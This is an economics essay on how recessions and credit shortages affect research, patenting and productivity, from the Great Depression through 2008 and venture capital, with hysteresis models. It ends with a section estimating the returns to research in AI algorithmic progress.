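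The Depression is therefore poor evidence that invention survives a cut in research, because companies did not cut their research spending. Corporate laboratories were still new and had plenty of room to grow. Companies today already spend heavily on research and may behave differently.

Field cites lists of major innovations, compiled by Alfred Kleinknecht and others, to show that the 1930s were inventive as well as productive. The lists peak in that decade. If they are right, they are also evidence against Shleifer's theory, since many new products appeared in a depressed market. But Griliches considered such lists too subjective to interpret with confidence. The text-based index by Kelly and colleagues shows a wave of breakthrough patents from 1920 to 1935, much of which came before the 1929 crash.

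#### Fewer independent inventors

The decline in patents came mainly from people working on their own. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2019) write that the Depression coincided with the largest shift in US history from invention outside firms to invention inside them. By 1988, according to Griliches, individuals received only a quarter of the patents granted to US inventors.

To find out whether the Depression helped to cause this, the three economists used a century of patents to compare areas that it hit hard with areas that it hit less hard. If independent invention had been declining for unrelated reasons, it should have fallen about equally in both. A later version, *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (2022), reports a large and lasting fall in independent patenting in the harder-hit areas and attributes it mostly to the loss of local finance. The fall was largest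 among young and inexperienced inventors. Large firms patented more, with the greatest increase among the same kind of inventor, which suggests that some people who would once have worked alone took jobs in company laboratories.

The decline was also larger for low-quality patents. An earlier version, *Crisis Innovation*, found no visible change in the number of later citations, even though inventors filed fewer patents. The inventors who moved into firms later produced patents with more impact. These results make the loss look modest, though citation records before 1947 are patchy.

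Bank distress also affected companies that did research. Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that those in counties with troubled banks produced fewer and less important patents, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national effect was muted because enough of these companies were in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital. This need not conflict with the rise in patenting by large firms, since companies near troubled banks could cut back while companies elsewhere expanded.

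The financial crisis had a muted effect on invention partly because of luck. It could have done far more harm if the bank failures had been concentrated around the big chemical and electrical laboratories.

#### How productivity grew while patents fell

Patents and productivity could move in opposite directions because they are only loosely connected. Suppose inventors file 1,000 patents a year, and the best 100 hold half of the total value, in line with the renewal studies described earlier. If a depression eliminates 200 of the other 900 at random, the count falls by 20% but the value falls by only 11%. Griliches estimated that patented inventions account for at most a quarter of TFP growth, so growth of 2% a year would slip to about 1.94%, a change too small to see in the data. He calculated that economists would have needed more than seven years of figures to detect the effect of the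 milder 1970s dip in patenting on productivity, even if nothing else had affected productivity.

Much of the productivity growth in the 1930s also came from using earlier inventions. Factories finished replacing overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors, a change mostly made in the 1920s. The railways, which held more than a quarter of the country's private business capital, raised their TFP growth from 1.6% to 2.9% a year by organising better, while their capital stock shrank. In electric utilities, TFP growth more than doubled, to 5.6%.

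Governments helped by building roads. The value of streets and highways rose from 6.5% of private capital in 1929 to 10.7% in 1941. When a new road lets a haulier make more deliveries with the same drivers and lorries, private TFP rises, because the road does not count among the firm's inputs.

The pattern across industries fits this account. Field (2006) calculates in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* that manufacturing, where the research laboratories were, produced 83% of TFP growth outside farming in the 1920s but only 48% in 1929–41. TFP growth within manufacturing was half as fast as before, although its research staff had multiplied. Those researchers' inventions may well have raised productivity after the war, as Field's larder argument implies, but they can't explain much of the growth in the 1930s.

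### Research and development in 2008

Unlike the figures for the 1930s, data for the 2008 financial crisis separate research, meaning the search for new knowledge, from development. Filippo Mezzanotti and Timothy Simcoe used census surveys in which about 1,100 large US firms reported the two separately. NBER's *Financial Stress Can Squeeze the 'R' Out of R&D* (2023) summarises their results.

One study compared firms in the same industry that entered 2008 with different ratios of debt to liquid assets (cash and assets easily turned into cash). Firms with more debt were more likely to need new loans just as lenders stopped lending. Where the ratio was higher by 0.5, R&D spending fell by 8%, mostly through job cuts. It stayed low after the crisis, possibly because skilled researchers are expensive to replace.

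Almost all of the cut fell on research. Across all American businesses, research made up only about a fifth of R&D spending in 2007, so research must have been cut by much more than 8%. Mezzanotti and Simcoe suggest that firms protect development because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors who keep improving their products. But a firm that stops exploring a new material may lose nothing for years.

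Over the next three to five years, the more exposed firms filed 6% to 7% fewer patents, which could be due to chance. Citations to their patents fell by 16% to 19%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The two results are consistent because patents depend more on development than on research. A firm that keeps its developers busy can go on filing patents even with fewer new discoveries to base them on.

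These figures compare more exposed firms with less exposed ones, so they don't measure how much invention the country lost. Total business spending on research, adjusted for inflation, rose from roughly $60 billion in 2007 to $75 billion in 2015. As in the Depression, financially stronger firms kept the total up.

Gustavo Manso, Benjamin Balsmeier and Lee Fleming found evidence that listed firms shift in recessions from work with a quick payoff towards exploration. Schumpeter's argument predicts this shift for firms that can afford it. The finding is also compatible with the most indebted firms cutting back on research.

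### Start-ups and venture capital

Start-ups usually have no profits to pay for research, so many depend on venture capital, money that specialist funds invest in young companies in return for a share of ownership. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, matched venture deals from 1976 to 2019 with 2.68 million patents granted to American firms. They counted a patent as venture-backed if the company applied for it between its first and last funding rounds.

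Only 3.6% of the patents were venture-backed, but these were much better than average. About 22% of them were among the most-cited 10% of patents filed in the same month, and 2.9% were in the top 1%. Venture-backed patents were also more likely to combine ideas from many fields and to cite academic research.

In recessions, venture-backed companies file fewer patents relative to other firms, and their patents outperform other patents by less. The table shows how many times as likely venture-backed patents were as other patents to be in the top 1% on each measure.

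| Measure | Normal times | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Range of fields drawn on | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Citations to academic research | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The share of patents that are venture-backed also falls by 5.6%, from 3.6% of the total to about 3.4%, which would be too small a change to notice in a national count. The drop is larger among the most-cited patents, of which venture-backed companies produce about 9% in normal times and 7% in recessions. These two figures come from multiplying the venture-backed share of all patents by the relative likelihood that a venture-backed patent is among the most cited.

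The top 1% is a fixed fraction of each month's patents, so when start-ups' share of it falls, other firms' share must rise. Howell and colleagues can therefore tell that fewer of the best patents in a recession come from start-ups, but not whether those patents are as good as the best ones in a boom.

#### Investors choose different companies

The decline occurs entirely among early-stage companies. Patents from later-stage companies are as good in recessions as at other times. Howell and colleagues compared each company's patents before and after a recession began and found no drop in quality. Recessions instead change which companies get funded. The number of early-stage deals falls by about 30%, while late-stage deals hardly change, and the entire drop in early-stage deals is with companies new to the investor.

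Venture funds have reasons to behave this way even when they have cash. Their own backers often cut back when share prices fall, so a fund can't be sure of raising more money, and it may need what it has to rescue companies it already owns. A new company that will need several more rounds of funding before it earns anything is also riskier when other investors may not provide them.

A shortage of funding explains the fall in start-ups' top-cited patents during recessions better than a shortage of good opportunities does. Howell and colleagues compared companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession with those that had raised it earlier or during the slump. Both groups faced the same economy, but only the second produced fewer top-cited patents. Funding also did not move from consumer goods, where sales suffer in a recession, to biotechnology, where products are years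 from sale, as it might have if opportunities were the problem. However, companies that raise money just before a recession may differ from the rest in other ways.

In the first four months of the pandemic, from early March 2020, weekly early-stage deals were 34% lower than in the five months before, while late-stage deals held up much better. How far an industry's deals fell had no clear relation to how far its share prices fell.

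Patent data suggest that the typical start-up founded in a recession is worse than one founded at other times, although investors sometimes say that recessions produce the best start-ups and can name famous examples. Patents are only one sign of a company's quality.

### Which inventors are most exposed

The inventors who suffer most in these episodes are those who need outside funding and have little track record. In the 1930s they were young people working alone, and in recent recessions they have been start-ups looking for their first investor. Large companies with cash are much safer and may even gain. Vukotić and colleagues find that when valuable new patents appear across the economy, firms with ample cash and little debt respond by raising their research spending, particularly in downturns, while heavily indebted firms do not.

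Shai Bernstein, Timothy McQuade and Richard Townsend found that even inventors with steady jobs avoid risky projects when their households are in financial distress. An engineer who has lost much of the family's savings may prefer a modest improvement that will certainly work.

The evidence is less consistent on which inventions disappear. The Depression mostly eliminated minor patents, whereas the indebted firms of 2008 and the start-ups of recent decades lost some of their most influential work. The difference probably depends on who was short of money. Many independent inventors in 1930 were patenting small devices, so few breakthroughs were lost when banks stopped lending to them. Venture funds look for unusually promising companies, so when they turn newcomers away, better-than-average ideas go unfunded.

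Research that is years from a product is the most vulnerable, because a firm can cut it without losing current sales, and the damage is slow to appear for the same reason. The firms that cut research in 2008 kept patenting at nearly the same rate, and it took years of citation data to show that other inventors were using the results less.

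## Whether progress lost in a recession is made up later

When a recession reduces research, some inventions arrive late. Hysteresis is a lasting loss of output or productivity caused by a temporary downturn. Whether a cut in research has this effect depends on β, which measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, technology never returns to its old path. If β is above zero, it gradually does, because the inventions missed during the slump can still be made and are easier to find than later ones.

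### What the models predict

Suppose research falls below its trend for two years and then returns to it, leaving technology slightly below its old path.

Under Romer's equation, where β is zero, growth returns to its old rate as soon as research is back on trend, so the percentage gap never closes.

Under Jones's equation, growth also depends on how advanced technology already is. Let g be the growth rate on the old path and d the gap, so that a d of 0.01 means that technology is 1% below the path. Research effort is the same as it would have been, so only the A^(−β) term differs. For a small gap,

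growth of A = g × (1 − d)^(−β) ≈ g × (1 + βd)

Technology therefore grows faster than normal by βgd a year. The gap shrinks by that amount, which means it closes at a rate of βg a year, and half of it has gone after

0.69 ÷ (βg) years

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a β of 3.4 and growth of 1.5%, the gap closes at 5.1% a year, and half of it has gone after about 14 years. The table shows how much of the gap remains for different values of β, all with 1.5% growth.

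| β | Years to close half the gap | Left after 10 years | Left after 25 years | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 46 | 86% | 69% | 47% |
| 2.5 | 18 | 69% | 39% | 15% |
| 3.4 | 14 | 60% | 28% | 8% |

When β is 1, the economy never recovers the index points lost in the slump, but they become a smaller share of a growing total. It recovers lost points only when β is above 1.

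Even with a β of 3.4, more than three-quarters of the gap remains after five years. The choice between the models therefore makes little difference to a forecast of the next few years.

The speed of recovery does not depend on the units of measurement, because a change of units that doubles β also halves g. On a steady path, βg equals λ times the growth rate of research, so fields whose research expands quickly also recover quickly. For chips, a β of 0.2 and growth of 35% a year give a recovery rate of 7% a year, so half the gap closes in 10 years. Chips recover faster than the economy as a whole, even though their β is much lower.

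Slower growth delays recovery. If growth stays at the US average since 2000, about 0.9% a year, and β is 3.4, half the gap would close in about 23 years.

This assumes that research returns to its old trend. If it stays 5% below trend permanently, technology in Jones's model settles about 1.5% below its old path (with a β of 3.4 and a λ of 1). In Romer's model, the growth rate stays lower, so the gap keeps widening. Firms could speed up the recovery by doing extra research after a slump, but hardly any of the German firms surveyed after 2020 were doing so.

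### How much progress a cut in research costs

Suppose research is 5% below trend for two years, similar to the shortfalls described earlier. If λ is 1, TFP growth drops from 1.5% to 1.425% a year, and after two years TFP is about 0.15% lower than it would have been. If λ is 0.75, the loss is about 0.11%.

These losses are small but lasting. If output falls in proportion to TFP, a gap that starts at 0.15% and closes at 5.1% a year reduces output by a total of about 3% of one year's output. If β is zero, the loss keeps accumulating. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by watching TFP, because the catch-up would add less than 0.01 percentage points to annual growth.

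### A much larger estimate

Massari and Shadmani (2025), in *Business cycles, R&D, and hysteresis*, estimate that when a shock raises unemployment to one percentage point above normal, TFP falls permanently by about 1.3%. That is almost nine times the loss in the example above.

They use a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables. Their data are quarterly US figures from 1949 to 2019 on TFP growth, growth in research spending, and cyclical unemployment, which is the unemployment rate minus the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of its normal level. Their TFP series corrects for idle staff and machines.

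If unemployment is higher than the equations predicted, something unforeseen has hit the economy, such as a banking crisis or a jump in interest rates. Massari and Shadmani use the equations to calculate how research and TFP usually develop after such a shock, without trying to identify what the shock was.

Surprises in these measures often occur in the same quarter. If unemployment and TFP are both worse than expected, for example, the data alone cannot show whether one affected the other. Massari and Shadmani therefore assume that, within a single quarter, neither unemployment nor research spending affects TFP, and research spending does not affect unemployment. The assumption about research and TFP is easy to accept, since cutting a laboratory's budget is unlikely to lower national productivity within three months.

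After a shock that raises unemployment by one percentage point, research growth stays below normal for nearly two years, and unemployment takes about four years to recover. TFP growth falls by at most half a percentage point a year, but it stays low for about as long as unemployment stays high, and the losses add up. The estimate of 1.3% hardly changes when Massari and Shadmani change their assumptions about which variables can affect each other within a quarter, or when they add six other economic variables and identify the shock differently.

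They also find that research falls slightly when productivity unexpectedly rises. This is hard to explain with theories such as Barlevy's, in which research rises and falls with profits, and easier to explain if research falls in recessions because credit is scarce.

#### Why the estimate is so much larger

An ordinary cut in research can't produce a loss of 1.3% under the idea production function. With 1.5% growth and a λ of 1, research would have to be 43% below trend for two years, or 17% below for five years, to cause that loss.

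Part of the difference is that the shocks in the data last a long time. If research stayed 5% below trend for four years instead of two, the loss would be 0.3%.

Much of the rest probably has little to do with research. The equations measure the total effect of a downturn on TFP, whether it comes through research or anything else. TFP starts to fall about a year after research spending does, which is very quick if the research first has to lead to an invention, then a product, and then customers. Massari and Shadmani's measure of research spending, like the Bloom team's, also includes software, so a retailer that cancels a new stock-control system counts as cutting research even though it is only forgoing technology that already exists.

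The method is also poorly suited to testing whether the loss is permanent. The main version uses the growth rate of TFP, so nothing in the equations pulls its level back towards the old path. When Massari and Shadmani use the level instead, the equations force TFP to return to that path, and the loss is only 0.6% before it fades. Neither version tests for the slow recovery that Jones's model predicts. With a β of 3.4, a gap of 1.3% would raise annual growth by about 0.07 percentage points, very hard to find in such noisy data.

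In the equations, booms and slumps also have equal and opposite effects, so a boom that lowers unemployment by one percentage point raises TFP by 1.3%. An equally strong boom could therefore make up a recession's loss, even if the economy would never recover it otherwise.

#### Applying the estimate to history

To see how much business cycles have mattered, Massari and Shadmani recalculate postwar history without the unemployment shocks. They find large effects in three episodes:

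- The boom of the late 1960s raised TFP by about 7.5% by the mid-1970s.
- The early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates to bring down inflation, cost about 5%.
- The Great Recession, which began at the end of 2007, cost about 6% by 2015.

Without the shocks, the difference in TFP growth between the fast and slow postwar periods would have been about half as large. Most of the ups and downs in TFP would still have happened.

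The Great Depression is hard to reconcile with a general rule of 1.3% per point. Unemployment was still 14% in 1937, so the rule would imply a loss of more than 10%, yet TFP grew quickly between 1929 and 1941. Companies were expanding their research at the time, and TFP might have grown even faster without the slump. But a rule estimated from milder postwar recessions may not hold in very different conditions.

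### Slower adoption of existing inventions

A recession can also hold back productivity by making firms slower to use existing inventions. *Medium-Term Business Cycles* (Comin and Gertler, 2006) examines whether the long swings between strong growth and stagnation in rich countries are a lasting response to ordinary booms and recessions. In their model, a shock unrelated to technology can produce such swings because it changes how fast technology improves.

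*Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar model to the years around 2008. In the model, researchers invent technologies, and other skilled workers then get them ready for use. Technologies raise productivity only once they are in use. In normal times, 5% of the technologies not yet in use come into use each quarter, so the average wait is five years. In a recession, the profits from using a new technology fall, so firms spend less on adopting it and the wait gets longer.

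They tested whether adoption slows in recessions using data on 26 technologies, from tufted carpets to CT scanners, that spread through British and American industry between 1947 and 2003. For each technology, they calculated the ratio of firms that had adopted it to firms that had not. When GDP was 1% further below trend, the ratio's annual growth rate was about 3.7 percentage points lower. In Britain, the spread of broadband and of online buying and selling among firms slowed by about 75% in 2008–09.

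TFP fell about 8 percentage points below its trend between 2005 and 2015, and Anzoategui and colleagues attribute about 6 of those points to changes in research and in the adoption of new technology. The main cause was less productive research up to 2007 and, after that, slower adoption because of the recession.

The model's estimate of how much the whole economy spends on adoption is inferred from output, investment, research spending and other series, not from direct data. The model also assumes that any influence on TFP other than research and adoption fades, with half of its effect gone in under four years. It therefore tends to attribute any decade-long slump in productivity to research and adoption. However, adoption responds to the business cycle only about half as strongly in the model as in the data on the 26 technologies, so the model does not exaggerate that response.

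#### Delayed adoption is easier to make up

A factory that postpones buying a better machine can still buy it later, because the machine has already been invented. In Anzoategui and colleagues' model, the stock of unused technologies was at its highest around 2015, so they argued that slow productivity growth need not continue. If adoption returned to its normal rate of 5% a quarter, half of the extra backlog would clear in about three and a half years. Lost research takes much longer to make up, and in their model it is never made up, because they assume that β is zero.

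If the whole loss of 6 points had been in the backlog, clearing half of it would have added almost a percentage point to annual TFP growth for more than three years, which should have been visible. Unemployment was back to normal by 2016, yet on BLS figures annual TFP growth was only about half a percentage point higher in 2019–25 than in 2005–19. The pandemic makes these years hard to interpret, but they give little support to the idea that there was a large stock of unused technology to adopt once the economy recovered.

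### Did the slowdown begin before 2008?

In *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, Fernald, Hall and colleagues (2017) object that the recession can't have caused the productivity slowdown because the slowdown came first. After adjusting TFP for the business cycle, they looked for changes in its average growth rate between 1956 and 2016. They found changes in 1973, 1995 and early 2006, but none during or after the recession. Professional forecasters had also begun to lower their ten-year forecasts of productivity growth before the financial crisis. Fernald and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the gains from information technology had ended, at least for a time.

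The 2006 date is uncertain. Tests that use only the data since 1981 cannot rule out that the underlying growth rate never changed. A different method suggests that the rate peaked around 2000 and had fallen by 0.72 percentage points by 2007, with a two-in-three chance that the true fall was between 0.32 and 1.27 points.

Innovation spending slowed even earlier. According to Fernald and colleagues, investment in intellectual property grew 8.1% a year from 1975 to 2000, 3.5% a year from 2000 to 2007 and about 3% a year after that. Under Jones's equation, with a β of 3.4, a λ of 1 and initial TFP growth of 1.5%, a slowdown of that size would reduce TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points within six years if research raised productivity without delay. So weaker growth of research after the technology bust of 2000 could explain part of the slowdown in TFP growth before 2008.

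The recession may have done damage even though the slowdown began before it. Massari and Shadmani also find that productivity growth began to fall in 2004 for reasons unrelated to the business cycle, but they attribute a further 6% loss to the recession. They call the match with the 6 points in Anzoategui and colleagues' study remarkable because the methods are so different. But the 6 points are measured from 2005 and include the decline that Anzoategui and colleagues blame on less productive research, so the part due to the recession is smaller. For the early 1980s, Massari and Shadmani find a loss of about 5%, whereas Anzoategui and colleagues say that the recession of 1981–82 had no tangible effect on productivity.

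#### Two explanations that fit the same data

The size of the loss after 2008 depends on how fast TFP would have grown without the recession. If underlying growth had already fallen by 0.72 percentage points, TFP would have been about 5% below its old trend after seven years even without the recession, which is close to the 6% that Massari and Shadmani attribute to the recession. They assume that the relationships between the variables in their equations stayed the same from 1949 to 2019, so some of the slowdown they attribute to unemployment may have had another cause.

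Causation could also run from productivity to the recession. Fernald and colleagues cite work by Olivier Blanchard and two co-authors suggesting that when people realise that productivity will grow more slowly, they cut their spending, which can weaken the economy. A downturn that was an early response to bad news about technology could then appear in the equations as the cause of slower productivity growth. Massari and Shadmani check for this by adding an existing measure of such news, and their results hold, but the measure ends in 2007, so the check leaves out the Great Recession.

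Comparing firms within a country avoids some of these problems, because a general slowdown in technology should affect firms with weak and strong finances alike. Elfsbacka-Schmöller and colleagues cite several such studies. Huber found in 2018 that when banks cut their lending to German firms, the firms invested less in innovation and became less productive. Duval and colleagues found in 2020 that firms that were more financially exposed before the 2008 crisis cut innovation more and then had slower productivity growth. There is also evidence that strong demand can raise productivity. Ilzetzki found in 2022 that large government orders during the Second World War raised productivity at American aircraft factories that were already short of capacity.

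These studies are better evidence than the national figures that a downturn can slow productivity growth. But they cannot show how much the whole economy loses, because customers and skilled staff may move from struggling firms to healthier ones. They also follow firms for too few years to show whether the loss fades over decades, as it would if β were well above zero.

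## How research effort turns into better AI

Forecasts of AI progress depend on the same two exponents as forecasts of economic growth: λ, the return to parallel effort, and β, which sets how quickly research gets harder. But the data on modern AI covers little more than a decade, companies keep much of it secret, and researchers don't agree on how to measure improvements in AI.

### Measuring better AI

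Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

One measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a company needs 1,000 chips for a month to train a model, and a year later needs only 250 to train an equally good one, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Researchers usually calculate it the way they calculate TFP, as the improvement left over after they account for extra inputs.

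Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. The AI company Anthropic informally estimates that better prompting, tools and other improvements made after pretraining add roughly another factor of three. Effective compute tracks how fast AI is improving, but it is a poor measure of what research achieves, because a company can raise it just by buying more chips.

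Researchers can also combine results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one capability score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's result on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. They can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

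A fourth measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before any reinforcement learning. After OpenAI released its record of this measure, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it misses everything a model learns during reinforcement learning. The table shows how much that can matter for OpenAI's models, using Kaplan's figures as reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

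| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI made almost no progress on loss but a great deal on score. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score.

Progress also sped up at different times on the two measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the best capability score almost doubled, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found no such change in OpenAI's loss until February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times as fast as before. OpenAI measured this loss on text from its own codebase, so loss on other kinds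 of text may have fallen less.

Researchers can't use a capability score directly in the idea production function because its zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero but could have chosen another, so a rise from 1 to 2 doesn't mean capability has doubled. Most studies therefore convert scores into the amount of computation that better algorithms save.

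### Counting AI research

AI research uses people, computation for experiments and, increasingly, computation to run AI systems that do some of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast these inputs have grown. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems to do research.

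In 2024, the final training runs of released models used only about 10% of the computation that OpenAI devoted to research and development. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Economists measure research effort across the whole economy by dividing research spending by wages. This would mismeasure effort in AI because the price of computation falls quickly while wages do not, so a company that spends the same amount on computation each year can run more and more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. The reasoning is that a company trying to get the most from its budget will spend more on the inputs that contribute more, although AI companies may be guessing which inputs those are.

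Suppose a third of the budget pays for staff, whose number doubles in a year, and the rest pays for experiments, which grow 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows about 2.8-fold. A forecaster who counted only staff would conclude that effort had doubled, and would overestimate how much each unit of effort achieved.

### How fast algorithms improve

Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They start from a simple equation:

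capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is how much capability a company gains by using more computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms. Computation and algorithms usually improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues separate them using three families of Llama models from Meta. Within each family, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same data and methods, so the larger ones are better only because they used more computation.

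On average, k is 0.168, so tenfold more computation adds about 0.39 to the score, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues subtract the effect of computation from each leading model's score and find that b has risen by 0.297 a year. A company could get the same gain as one year's rise in b by using about 6 times as much computation (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

The value of k comes from only twelve models, four from each of three Llama generations. The first two generations imply that efficiency grows about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

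Another weakness is that companies rarely publish how much computation they use. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that outsiders have generally overestimated how much Anthropic uses, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish also says that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms and not just from more computation. If outside estimates for leading models were right at the start of a three-year period but three times too high by the end, a measured sixfold yearly gain would actually be almost ninefold. An error of the same proportion throughout would not affect the measured gain.

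Older estimates are lower. In 2024, Ho and other co-authors estimated, using data from 2012 to 2023, that pretraining efficiency rose about threefold a year. The newer estimate is higher partly because it includes reinforcement learning and other improvements made after pretraining.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page objects that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drive the result, because their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. When a rival matches such a model with much less computation, the measured requirement drops sharply even if the best algorithms have hardly changed.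 The figure is useful for predicting how soon smaller companies can copy a leading model, but it probably overstates how fast research advances the frontier.

### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the size of the training run, whereas all these estimates treat it as a single number for every size. Since the early 2010s, algorithms have become tens of thousands of times more efficient for companies training the largest models, but the gains are far smaller for those training small ones. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as pretraining efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale.

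Two changes were especially important. Around 2017 and 2018, developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In 2022, developers also corrected how they divided computation between making a model larger and training it on more text. This correction also saves proportionally more computation in larger runs.

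An old idea can look like new progress if its benefit grows with the size of the training run. Suppose a new design saves nothing in a run of 10^18 operations, 90% of the computation in a run of 10^22 and 99% in a run of 10^26. A company adopts it once and makes no other algorithmic improvements, but makes its training runs 4.5 times larger every year. Its algorithmic efficiency, measured against the old design, will still rise by about 46% a year. A forecaster who credited this growth to current research would wrongly expect it to continue even if training runs stopped getting larger.

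Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful interpretation. Companies may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they were building ever-larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. If computation stopped growing, they might find better ways to use small runs. Some evidence suggests they could. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which is small by current standards. That is a gain of about 2.5 times a year, well above the rate that Gundlach and colleagues find at small scale, although the two studies measure different things.

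### From chess data to an estimate of β

Erdil and colleagues give the clearest example of how researchers estimate diminishing returns in software. They studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years.

They measured output by the gain in the chess program Stockfish's rating, which was 255 points between 2013 and 2024. A chess program plays better with more computing time, so they could convert each rating gain into the computing time it saved. About 100 rating points correspond to a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day to check whether a proposed change made the program stronger. This is closer to a measure of computation for experiments than a count of researchers.

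The ratio λ/β is the long-run growth in efficiency that each 1% of growth in research supports. The easiest way to estimate it is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so λ/β would be about 2.4.

Erdil and colleagues then fitted the full idea production function. It implies that between any two dates

A₂^β − A₁^β = constant × the sum of S^λ over the days between

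where A₁ and A₂ are the program's efficiency at the two dates and S is the number of tests on each day. For each possible pair of β and λ, the equation predicts how much Stockfish should have improved in each interval. They added random variation, including occasional jumps, because in 2020 the program improved suddenly when its developers added a small neural network. They then looked for the pair that made the actual history most likely.

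The best fit was a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39, so doubling the program's efficiency slows further growth by 28%, and doubling the amount of testing speeds it up by only 31%. λ/β is 0.83, about a third of the simple estimate. The simple estimate is higher because it assumes Stockfish could keep improving at its past pace, which was much faster than its growth in testing could support in the long run.

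This evidence is better than what most fields have. If testing had no effect on progress, a relationship this strong would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress that seems to come from the extra tests would have come from the ideas anyway. Chess is also a narrow problem with a clear score, unlike most of what people want from AI.

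### Estimates for AI

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run figure for progress and a count of authors who published on the subject. They combined these with deliberately vague starting assumptions about β and λ. Their central estimate of λ/β is 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, with a range from 0.5 to 3.7.

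The ranges for β alone are much wider. In computer vision, β could be between 0.22 and 4.05, so doubling efficiency might slow further progress by anywhere from 14% to 94%.

Cunningham and colleagues made a newer estimate for language models by dividing growth rates. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and computation for experiments all triple each year, which gives a λ/β of 1. Since both inputs grow at the same rate, the estimate doesn't depend on how companies split their budgets between them.

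The result depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use. The next table keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year and sets λ to 1. It shows the β implied by each of the estimates above and by two others that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain a year | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5-fold | 2.7 |
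| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 2.5-fold | 1.2 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024, pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025, all stages | 3.5-fold | 0.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, capability scores | 6-fold | 0.6 |
| Ho, 2026, all stages | 10-fold | 0.5 |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 16- to 60-fold | 0.4 to 0.3 |

The estimate of β also depends on which input the forecaster counts. If efficiency triples while staff double, counting only staff lowers β from 1.0 to about 0.6.

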